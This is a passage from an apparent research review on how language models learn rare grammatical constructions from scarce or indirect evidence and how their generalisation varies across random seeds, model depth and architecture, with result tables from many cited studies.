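|---|---|---|---|
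| a whopping ninety pages | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 2.30 |
| a ninety whopping pages | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.15 |
| a ninety pages | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ | 1.54 |

The raw probability of "a ninety pages" would be 10,000 times that of the correct phrase, only because it lacks the rare word "whopping". SLOR ranks the correct phrase first. It also makes models trained on different versions of the corpus easier to compare, since editing the corpus changes the word frequencies.

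A model passed an item only if the correct phrase scored higher than all four faulty versions. A model that guessed each comparison would pass (1/2)⁴ of the items, or 6.25%. The models trained on the whole corpus passed about 70%, and those trained without any of the 2,448 examples passed 47%. Programs that only count sequences of two or four words passed none. Two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, reached 78% and 83% with a score based on log-probability alone.

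Deleting one utterance in 5,000 therefore lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points, a clear effect of scarce data. But the models kept about two thirds of their accuracy without a single detected example. Like people, they also gave low scores to "a blue five pencils", in which the adjective describes each pencil separately.

Missed examples are unlikely to explain this. In a sample checked by hand, the search pattern found 17 of 18 examples, and the one it missed contained a typo. Misra and Mahowald also simulated an imperfect search by replacing 300 examples with scrambled phrases, which hardly changed the results.

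### Scrambled phrases and related constructions

Misra and Mahowald tested whether a model learns any word order equally well from 2,448 examples. They replaced the real phrases in the corpus with scrambled ones, such as "ninety whopping a pages", and adapted the test so that the scrambled order counted as correct. Models trained on this corpus passed only 37% of the items on the scrambled order, but about 43% of the items on the real construction, which they had never seen. The rest of the corpus must therefore contain text that supports "a whopping ninety pages" but not the scrambled version.

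Misra and Mahowald tested several candidates for this text. They removed each one in turn, along with the construction itself, and repeated other text so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens.

| Text removed | Example | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| The same pattern with other determiners | the usual forty dollars | 15,781 |
| "A few", "a couple" or "a dozen" with a plural | a few plums | 55,373 |
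| These phrases, plus plural measures treated as singular | 6 months is a long time | 62,744 |
| "A" or "an" with an adjective, until adjectives and numerals were equally common after the article | a long walk | 571,874 |

Removing "the usual forty dollars" and similar phrases had almost no effect, although they look most like the construction. Each of the other three removals clearly lowered the scores of correct phrases. Removing plural measures treated as singular made unseen examples of the construction 36.5% less probable on average. Removing 571,874 random utterances had a smaller effect, so the loss of text was not the reason for the drop. All the effects were weaker when the construction itself stayed in the corpus.

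The models seem to combine a grammatical regularity with a surface cue. The regularity is that "a" can introduce a plural amount, as in "a few plums". The cue is that adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numerals do, which favours "a beautiful five" over "a five beautiful". Balancing these frequencies also lowered the scores of the four-word counting program, while the other removals had little effect on it. The models' success on this construction may therefore come partly from a shortcut that happens to give the right answer.

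The variety of the examples also mattered. Misra and Mahowald divided the 2,448 utterances into two halves, one with many different words in the construction and one in which the same few words kept recurring, as in "a great many things". Models trained on the varied half gave higher scores to new examples. The result was similar when only the adjectives or only the nouns varied, but varying the numerals made little difference. How often a construction occurs therefore only partly predicts how well a model will handle it.

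### Searching for indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which other constructions might help. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead chose sentences using an influence function, which estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training sentence counted slightly more or less. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena, using five eight-layer models trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each phenomenon, they set aside all sentences that contained it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus.

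They then retrained the models without these sentences. For every phenomenon and every model, this lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for a different phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the selected sentences helped mainly with the phenomenon they were chosen for. They met some of the grammatical conditions that define that phenomenon 4.7 times as often as the random sentences.

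The largest losses were mostly on phenomena where the original models were already weak, including one where they scored 55% and another where they scored 31%. Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 direct examples for the five phenomena that had enough of them, and this did less harm than removing the indirect evidence. But many direct examples remained, so the comparison doesn't show that direct examples are unimportant.

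Other evidence suggests that models do not always generalise this way. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Oba and colleagues added invented words to a training corpus. Models learned from direct examples, in which the invented word stood right before "loves herself", but not from indirect ones, in which "helping the child" came between them. Sindlinger and colleagues ask whether models that do well on filtered corpora have learned a general rule or rely on leftover word combinations. For "a beautiful five days", the word-counting programs failed completely, so simple word combinations are unlikely to explain the whole result. The two tasks also differ, since Oba and colleagues tested what models learn about a new word, while Misra and Mahowald tested a new arrangement of familiar ones.

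Sindlinger and colleagues also checked influence functions, using filtered corpora of up to 5.6 billion tokens. On average, the sentences with high scores were relevant to the test, but they did not always contain the phenomenon in question. This agrees with what Dai and colleagues found. A developer checking whether a construction is well covered therefore has to look beyond exact matches in the training data.

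### The form and meaning of "let alone"

A model may prefer the correct form of a construction without learning what the construction means. "Max won't eat shrimp, let alone squid" implies that Max is even less likely to eat squid. *Unpacking Let Alone* (Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) trained the same kind of model as Misra and Mahowald on the same corpus, where "let alone" occurs fewer than 300 times.

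They tested three restrictions on its form. "Let alone" normally needs a negation, so "I could lift the blue crate let alone the red crate" is wrong. It cannot join two complete clauses, and it cannot appear in sentences like "It is the blue crate let alone the red crate that I couldn't lift". Such changes may make any sentence less probable, so Scivetti and colleagues used "and" as a control. If S is the SLOR of a sentence, the model passes when

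S(original, let alone) − S(changed, let alone) ≥ S(original, and) − S(changed, and).

For the model to pass, the change had to harm the sentence with "let alone" at least as much as the one with "and". Each item appeared with the colours in both orders and counted as correct only if the model passed both times, so chance was 25%.

To test meaning, they gave the model "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses" and compared two continuations, one in which the black pair was more expensive and one in which the red pair was. The table shows the percentage of items the model passed, averaged over two seeds, after training on the whole corpus and on filtered versions of it.

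| Training text | Needs negation | Can't join clauses | Can't follow "It is" | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 98.6 | 88.1 | 96.5 | 4.9 |
| Without "let alone", "much less", "never mind" and "not to mention" | 91.9 | 97.6 | 93.7 | 9.3 |
| Also without "more than" and "less than" | 84.9 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 11.2 |
| Without any sentence containing "let" | 71.8 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Without any sentence containing "alone" | 85.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

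The models learned the form well, even without any examples of "let alone" or its closest relatives. As a check, Scivetti and colleagues made two changes that "let alone" allows, and the models passed 31.1% and 37.5% of those items, fairly close to the expected 25%. But the models' knowledge of the form depended on seeing "let" and "alone" in other sentences. Even when neither word appeared in training, the models passed 62.9% of the negation items, so that test must be partly solvable without knowing the construction, perhaps because "and" is slightly less natural after a negation.

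The score of 4.9% for meaning is far below the 25% expected by chance, but this does not necessarily mean the models had the meaning backwards. The 25% figure assumes that results for the two colour orders are independent, like coin tosses. A model that always favours the black pair as more expensive will pass in one order and fail in the other, which gives a score of zero. The differences in SLOR were also close to zero, so the models barely favoured either answer. The items are solvable, since GPT-4.1, a much larger model, chose the right continuation 94% of the time when prompted to pick one.

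### Paired-focus constructions in larger models

"Let alone", "much less", "never mind" and "not to mention" are called paired-focus constructions because each compares two highlighted parts of a sentence. In May 2026, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues tested 36 models on all four in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*. They suspected the earlier test was too artificial, since nothing about a red or black pair of sunglasses suggests which costs more. Their new items used adjectives that form a natural scale, as in "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one". In the continuation, lifting a tiny rock was described as either easier or harder than lifting a huge one.

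A model could choose "easier" from general knowledge about rocks, so the researchers used the same sentence with "or" as a control. A model passed if replacing "or" with "let alone" shifted its preference further towards the continuation that the construction implies. Chance accuracy was 50%. The table shows the average percentage accuracy over the four constructions for some of the models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Form | Meaning |
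|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 160 million | 260 billion | 98.0 | 36.2 |
| Pythia-1b | 1 billion | 260 billion | 97.5 | 71.3 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 1.4 billion | 260 billion | 96.7 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-12b | 12 billion | 260 billion | 96.3 | 96.5 |
| Ettin encoder | 400 million | 2 trillion | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Olmo3-7b | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 94.6 | 80.1 |

Even small models got the form right, but most models below about 400 million parameters scored near or below chance on meaning. Larger models generally did better, with exceptions such as Pythia-1.4b. The number of training tokens had no clear effect once the researchers took model size into account. Like other comparisons of models of different sizes, these results cannot show whether depth made the difference.

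The two studies of "let alone" disagree less than their main results suggest. The 2025 study trained small models on 100 million words and used arbitrary colours, while the 2026 study mostly tested existing models trained on far more text and used meaningful scales. They also counted passes differently, so their scores are not directly comparable. Better test items alone were not enough for models to pass, since those trained on about as much text as BabyLM provides also failed the new meaning test.

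"Let alone" is about as rare in Pythia's training data (2,874 occurrences per billion tokens) as in BabyLM. But Pythia's 260 billion training tokens contain about 750,000 occurrences, compared with fewer than 300 in BabyLM.

Scivetti and colleagues also tested copies of Pythia-12b saved during training. The model learned the form of "let alone" early and its meaning much later, and its progress on meaning correlated moderately with its progress on questions about physical relations. By the end of training, the phrase shifted the model's predictions in the right direction even in absurd sentences such as "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", which implies that the tiny rock is harder to lift. Two smaller models from the Ettin family depended more on whether the implication was plausible. Such a model could interpret ordinary examples correctly and still fail on an unusual one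 with the same grammar.

### Words that occur only a few times

The effect of scarce data is easier to measure for single words, because a program can count them exactly. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) built tests from the vocabulary of two BabyLM corpora, one with 10 million words and one with 100 million. It grouped nouns and verbs by frequency, from those that occurred once to those that occurred more than 512 times. A large model, Llama 3.1 405B, then wrote sentences with these words.

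Each item has two correct sentences and two faulty ones. Swapping the nouns in "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" gives "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea". Every word appears equally often in the correct and faulty sentences, so a general preference for "cat" over "boat" does not help a model tell them apart. For items about meaning, Algayres and colleagues also checked that the training text contained enough information. They replaced the rare word with the invented word "blick", gave Llama one training sentence containing it, and kept the item only if Llama identified which of two new sentences used "blick" correctly.

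They tested eight kinds of model, each trained on both corpora. The table shows the models' average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most common words to the rarest. It also shows the spread ratio, which is the accuracy gap between the best and worst model on the rarest words divided by the same gap on the most common words.

| Task | Faulty example | Loss, 10M words | Loss, 100M words | Spread ratio, 10M | Spread ratio, 100M |
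|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | The boat is sleeping on the mat | 31.9 | 29.1 | 1.44 | 3.80 |
| Word form | He couldn't sleeping last night | 19.9 | 17.5 | 1.80 | 2.38 |
| Agreement | The strategists analyzes | 12.6 | 7.9 | 0.90 | 1.26 |

Overall accuracy stayed above chance even for words that occurred only once. Rarity hurt performance most on meaning and least on agreement. White and Arase likewise found that agreement held up well with rare words. Algayres and colleagues suggest that a tokenizer that splits off the plural "-s" lets a model check agreement without knowing the noun.

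Among models trained on 100 million words, the gap between the best and worst models on the meaning task was almost four times as large for the rarest words as for the most common ones. The architecture and training method therefore matter more when examples are scarce. The models differed in several ways and had similar numbers of parameters, so the experiment does not show which design choice was responsible.

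The models also learned a word better from the larger corpus than from the smaller one when it occurred equally often in both, so they must have benefited from the surrounding text, as they did with "a beautiful five days". Putting one training sentence with the rare word in front of the test sentence raised accuracy on meaning by about 5 points for words with fewer than eight occurrences, so the models could use the missing information when they received it. The added sentence usually lowered accuracy on more common words and on the other two tasks.

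### When a sentence pattern signals the subject

Scarce examples give a model too little information, but plentiful examples can also contain a misleading cue, sometimes by accident. The open model Tülu3 adds "i hope it is correct" to some answers to two-part mathematics questions, and *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces this behaviour to training examples that contain the phrase. When the researchers deleted the phrase from the examples, the trained model never used it. When they varied the share of examples with the phrase, its frequency in the model's answers changed too.

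In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) planted a cue in the training data by giving each subject area, such as countries or genres, its own sentence pattern. A pattern here is a sequence of word classes, for example adverb, verb, name, participle. Each example linked two names in deliberately vague wording, as in "Catalonia is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Spain". The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 such examples and then asked the models for the second name.

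The table shows the share of correct answers for the 13-billion-parameter model after further training to follow instructions. "Own pattern" means the pattern associated with the fact's subject area in training, and "other pattern" means one from another subject area.

| Test wording | Example for countries | Own pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 0.94 | 0.40 |
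| Synonyms | is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same word classes | operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between | 0.84 | 0.50 |

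The instruction-trained models of all three sizes scored 0.90 to 0.94 with the fact's own pattern, whether it used the training wording, synonyms or antonyms. With a pattern from another subject area, their scores fell by 0.37 to 0.54. The largest model was no more resistant to this change than the smallest. With the training wording, the score fell by 0.54 at 13 billion parameters and 0.51 at 1 billion.

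These results show that a model can learn to use sentence structure as a signal of what a question is about. But the vague wording left the models few other signals. Given "There is a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", one model answered "province", which counted as wrong although it is a reasonable continuation. The antonyms provide stronger evidence, because the models usually gave the same answer even when the sentence seemed to deny the connection. A model trained on clearly worded questions might rely less on sentence structure.

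In one example from the study, a model answered "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same word classes in the same order. The shared pattern could explain this, but so could a strong association between "Paris" and "France". The result was also not typical of the fine-tuning experiment, where the instruction-trained models gave the expected answer to random words in the right pattern at most 24% of the time. The pattern had much more influence when the words still formed a fluent sentence.

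Shaib and colleagues then tested models without planting anything. They used prompt patterns from FlanV2, a collection of training tasks, including patterns for classifying the sentiment of tweets and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the share of correct answers after they replaced words in the prompts with synonyms.

| Model | Tweets, own pattern | Tweets, other pattern | Inference, own pattern | Inference, other pattern |
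|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Three of the four models did worse with other patterns, but the way the researchers sorted the prompts makes this hard to interpret. They didn't know which patterns each model had seen with which inputs, so they counted a pattern as the input's own if the model had answered the original wording correctly, and as another pattern if it had answered wrongly. A prompt that failed in its original wording is likely to fail again when a few words are replaced with synonyms, whatever the reason. Any model that is sensitive to phrasing would therefore show some gap, even if it had never linked a pattern with a subject area. OLMo-2-7B is also the only one of the four known to have trained on these tasks.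 The fine-tuning experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the patterns before they saw any answers.

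## Repeated training runs that differ only by chance

Developers usually train a model once, so when it misreads a rare sentence, the cause could be the architecture, the data or chance. Retraining the model with different random seeds, while keeping everything else the same, shows how much chance contributes. It also tests whether a benchmark score predicts behaviour. If ten runs produce models that have the same score but disagree about a rare sentence, that score can't be used to predict how a model from an eleventh run will interpret it.

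### One hundred copies of BERT

Early experiments of this kind found large differences between seeds on artificial tasks. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found large differences after training on ordinary English. They trained 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT, an older transformer that reads in both directions, on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him". The training pairs came from a collection called MNLI. The seed changed only the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training pairs.

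On new MNLI pairs, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then gave them HANS, an out-of-distribution test that targets three shortcuts:

| Shortcut | What it assumes | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A sentence implies any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor |
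| Subsequence | A sentence implies any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced |
| Constituent | A sentence implies any complete clause or phrase inside it | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept |

For each shortcut, HANS also contains pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer. This makes six main categories, each with five sentence types. A model that guesses scores 50%, because "contradiction" and "neutral" count as one answer.

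The copies behaved fairly consistently in five of the six categories. They all scored at least 93% where the shortcuts work, and 24% or less where the subsequence or constituent shortcut fails. But scores ranged from 5% to 55% where the lexical overlap shortcut fails. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some sentence types on which a shortcut fails.

| Sentence type | Example of a false conclusion | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
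|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Garden path | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived → The actors presented the doctors | 2 | 6 | 13 |
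| Clause after "unless" | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | 14 | 41 | 70 |

The results that were consistent across copies were often poor. Nearly every copy misread the passives and the garden-path sentences, so one copy's results would have predicted the others'. One copy's results would not have predicted the others' on sentences with swapped subjects and objects, although these are among the simplest in the test. Copies that always used the shortcut had almost the same MNLI score as copies that often avoided it, so few MNLI pairs can distinguish them. A stable average can also hide variation, as it did for the "unless" sentences, which belong to a category whose overall scores stayed between 3% and 24%.

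### Training sentences that settle the rule

Researchers can study such choices more precisely with artificial training data that fits two rules equally well. In the question task from earlier experiments, a model turns "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules produce the correct question here. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On test sentences like the second, a model scores 100% if it always follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it always follows the linear one.

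Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained six-layer transformers from scratch on this task, with 50 seeds for each version of the data. The question examples always fitted both rules, but the models also had to copy some statements unchanged, and the researchers varied these statements. Some contained centre embedding, a clause placed in the middle of another, as in the unicorn sentence where "who doesn't sing" separates the subject from its verb. Others were right-branching, with the extra clause at the end.

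Every model got all the familiar questions right. None of the models trained from the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule without centre-embedded statements to copy. When all the copied statements had centre embedding, the models strongly favoured that rule. The sentences in the copying task therefore influenced how the models formed questions.

Qin and colleagues found a similar effect when models had to change "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" to the present tense. The verb should be "smiles", but a model that uses the nearest noun writes "smile". When only 5% of the training sentences had centre embedding, most training runs did worse than chance on sentences like this. When the share rose to as much as half, most runs learned the correct rule.

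Mixing the two kinds of statement in the question task made the outcome depend more on the random seed. In some runs, accuracy on the deciding sentences kept swinging during training, while accuracy on familiar ones stayed perfect. In the runs that stabilised, accuracy on the deciding sentences always ended at 0% or 100%, whatever the mixture. With 10% right-branching statements, some stable runs learned one rule and some learned the other.

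Qin and colleagues also varied how many different sentence structures appeared in the centre-embedded statements, while keeping the number of statements at 50,000. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With five to 20, results were unstable. With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the general rule. A developer who counted only the training sentences with centre embedding would miss this difference. The sentences came from a simple artificial grammar with a vocabulary of 72 tokens, so the thresholds may not hold for real text.

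### Three layers or six

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models with 80 random seeds per setting on the question task. When 10% of the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule, some models scored 0% on the deciding sentences and others scored between 80% and 100%, so hardly any scored near the average.

They then set this share to 90% and varied the number of layers, keeping 512-number vectors and eight attention heads per layer. The three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%. The six-layer models split into two groups, most at 100% and some at 0%. The split also appeared in a continuous measure of error, so it did not arise merely from counting answers as right or wrong.

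This is the closest evidence that depth makes behaviour more variable. The data and the width stayed the same, and 80 seeds are enough to show the shape of each distribution. Someone who knew that a six-layer model answered every familiar question correctly could not predict whether it would get all the unusual ones right or none.

However, adding layers at a fixed width also adds parameters, so the larger size could be the cause. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of many sizes split into good and bad groups, whether the researchers varied width or depth. Depth did have a separate effect on this task, since one-layer models failed on the longer numbers however wide they were.

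The three-layer models in the question task were unpredictable in a different way, because they followed neither rule consistently. A person can tell which rule a six-layer model follows from a few sentences, but would have to test each three-layer model on many. Suppose that 80% of the six-layer models score 100% and the rest score 0%. Two random copies then follow different rules with a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, so on average they disagree on 32% of sentences. Two three-layer models that each get 70% right, with unrelated errors, disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. By this measure the deeper models could be more consistent, although all their disagreements come from pairs that follow different rules and so disagree on every sentence.

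Petty and colleagues trained only one model per depth in their depth experiments, so two clusters could also explain their erratic results for passive sentences.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, compared models of different depths on a simpler task. They trained 270 small transformers, 90 each with one, two and three layers, to judge strings of brackets. The training data fitted two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring proper nesting. The string ")(" satisfies the first rule but not the second. Every model judged at least 99% of familiar strings correctly.

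On strings for which the counting and nesting rules give different answers, the one-layer models never learned to apply the nesting rule. Most of them counted, but 18 judged these strings by the first bracket alone, a shortcut that would have failed on many familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that this shortcut was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar input. Only 2% of the two-layer models leaned towards counting. The three-layer models varied widely. Twenty almost always followed the counting rule, while 13 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time.

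Variation between seeds therefore increased from two layers to three, but one-layer models could also split into two groups. Weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero, made the copies more alike, and every one-layer model trained with it learned to count. The number of attention heads made no significant difference. LSTMs, which had more parameters than any of these transformers, all tended towards nesting. Larger models therefore do not always vary more, and the type of architecture can matter more than model size.

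### Larger models

Training a large model 80 times is very expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took existing Qwen2.5 models and replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They trained each copy on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With 10% MMLU questions, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because its models did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20% MMLU questions, the lower group disappeared.

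The copies with 1.5 billion parameters already answered consistently at 10%, and split only when the share was lower. Here the larger model was more predictable, the opposite of the result for three and six layers. But the researchers trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so size may not be the only reason.

Even a much larger model can vary widely. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen3.6 model with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They did this three times and changed only the seed:

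| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Requested answer line missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or training method that they had measured. In one configuration, changing the seed reduced the share of true statements that the model labelled "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. All three copies in the table reasoned in Greek, so the seed did not change everything about their behaviour. The weakest copy often left out the answer line, which suggests that part of its problem was following instructions. Three runs are too few to show how often such a failure occurs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that reliably detecting a 3.2-point difference between two training methods would take about 40 seeds for each.

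Other fine-tuning runs are far more consistent. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), copies of a 7-billion-parameter model differed on only 16 to 32 of 1,000 predictions in an image-related task. Even so, more training examples appeared to improve the results with one seed, but this effect disappeared with three new seeds.

How much the copies disagree depends strongly on the task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On classifying the sentiment of film reviews, two copies agreed on 98.1% of examples on average. On COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, they agreed on only 67.6%, with an average accuracy of 73.2%. Two models with this accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on about 60%, so the copies' errors overlapped only slightly more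 than they would by chance.

Fine-tuning seeds leave the pretraining unchanged. To study differences that arise during pretraining, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared ten separately trained models at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two models whose error had jumped during training. Agreement on individual answers was only moderate. On two science tests it was about 0.5 on a scale called Cohen's kappa,

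κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models would agree on 25% of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they actually agree on 62.5%.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of these seeds per model size and compared the probabilities the models gave to every possible next token. On common words, the models ended up fairly similar. On rare words, they were less alike after training than before it, when every model gave all tokens roughly the same probability. The larger models slowly became more alike again late in training, but the smallest hardly did. The models went through broadly similar phases on BLiMP's minimal pairs. The results do not show separately what happens with rare constructions made of common words.

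Larger models disagree less, but the improvement is slow. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, combined the predictions of several models by averaging their logits. They measured disagreement by how much this reduced the error, compared with the models' average error. If all the models agree, the reduction is zero. Across several families of models, the disagreement was roughly proportional to

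N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20,

where N is the number of parameters. Making a model ten times larger therefore reduces disagreement by only 17 to 37%. It shrank more slowly on tokens that were hard to predict. It was also higher on specialised text, such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checkable proofs.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained small models that shared the first part of their training and then saw the remaining data in different orders. According to their fitted formula, models that share the first half of training disagree about 63% less than models trained completely separately. This agrees with a conjecture by McCoy and colleagues that their BERT copies might have varied even more if each had been pretrained separately.

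Much of a model's grammar nevertheless depends little on the seed. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena in 96 configurations each, using a learning score based on accuracy. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, and only a tenth of the gaps were above 0.160. Gaps tended to be larger for phenomena on which accuracy was low.

### When the data fits more than one rule

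McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data about equally well, and that the starting weights and the order of the examples determine which one a model reaches. This can happen without depth or non-linearity. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ each equal 1 if a particular cue is present and 0 if it is absent. In the training data, the two cues always occur together, and the correct output is 1 when they do. Any weights that add to 1 fit the data perfectly.

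Because the cues never occur separately, training in small steps changes both weights by the same amount. Starting weights of 0.1 and 0.2 end at 0.45 and 0.55. If a test input contains only the first cue, this model outputs 0.45, while a copy with the two starting weights exchanged outputs 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the two models give opposite answers, although neither makes any errors on the training data.

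Depth can make the difference much larger. If each cue now passes through a chain of weights, one per layer, its effect on the output is the product of those weights. Suppose the weights all start at 0.1 in the first chain and 0.2 in the second. The update to each weight is proportional to the product of the other weights in its chain, so the stronger chain grows faster.

| Layers | Final effect of the first cue | Final effect of the second cue |
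|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.995 |

Every one-layer copy uses both cues, while a three-layer copy relies almost entirely on the cue that had the larger starting weights, so different seeds produce two clearly separate groups. This toy model has no activation functions, so depth alone causes the split. The six-layer transformers may have split for a different reason, but the example shows how depth could turn a small chance difference into near-total reliance on one rule. Training examples in which the cues occur separately would remove the ambiguity at any depth.

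The experiments support a similar division of roles, in which the data determines which rules remain possible, the architecture and training settings make some of those rules more likely, and the seed determines which one a model learns. Qin and colleagues used the same architecture for every version of the question task, and changing the copied statements increased the number of seeds that learned one rule from none of the 50 to most of them. McCoy's copies also shared one architecture and were consistent on most of HANS, so a deep non-linear network does not vary on every kind of input. In the bracket experiment, however, transformers and LSTMs tended towards different rules after training on the same kind of strings, and both the number of layers and weight decay changed how often the transformers learned each rule.

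Adding data that favours the hierarchical rule does not always lead a model to learn it. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, some models still learned the linear rule when all the copied statements favoured the hierarchical one. The researchers suggest that these statements may not have been varied enough.

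## Comprehension tests on syntactically difficult sentences

People who cannot repeat a model's training run have to work with the one copy that its developer released. They can give it difficult sentences, ask what the sentences mean and look for a pattern in the errors.

### Clauses nested inside clauses

"The cat that the dog chased meowed" has one centre-embedded clause, and "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over" has two. At any depth, the verbs come in the reverse order of the nouns, so the last noun goes with the first verb. In the second sentence, the truck hit the car, the car bumped the bicycle, and the bicycle fell over.

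Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, used this structure for a test called CenterBench. It has 360 sentences with one to six embedded clauses, half of them plausible and half implausible. Each noun has six questions, for a total of 9,720. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", the easy questions ask what the mailman did and whom he affected. Medium questions ask how many entities the sentence contains and, indirectly, what the dog did. Hard questions ask what led to the mailman's action and what followed from it.

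An algorithm generated the implausible sentences by pairing each noun with a verb that suits the next noun, and the last noun with a verb that suits the first. One example is "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied".

| Noun | Verb according to the grammar | Verb that suits the noun |
|---|---|---|
| bicycle | taxied | pedaled past |
| airplane | whistled at | taxied |
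| train | pedaled past | whistled at |

On the implausible sentences, a model that matches nouns with verbs by meaning will therefore find a suitable but wrong verb for every noun, so world knowledge actively misleads it.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, accuracy fell gradually from about 80% with one embedded clause to between 24% and 52% with six, depending on the model and the kind of sentence.

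Madhusudan and colleagues report that the advantage for plausible sentences grew with the number of clauses and was more than 9 percentage points at six clauses. Their scores for each model suggest that most of this growth happens by three clauses. Averaged over the three models, the advantage is about 1 point with one clause, 7 with two, 10 with three, 12 with four and five, and 11 with six.

The advantage also depends strongly on the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for sentences with six embedded clauses. The DeepSeek reasoning model in the table is R1, from 2025.

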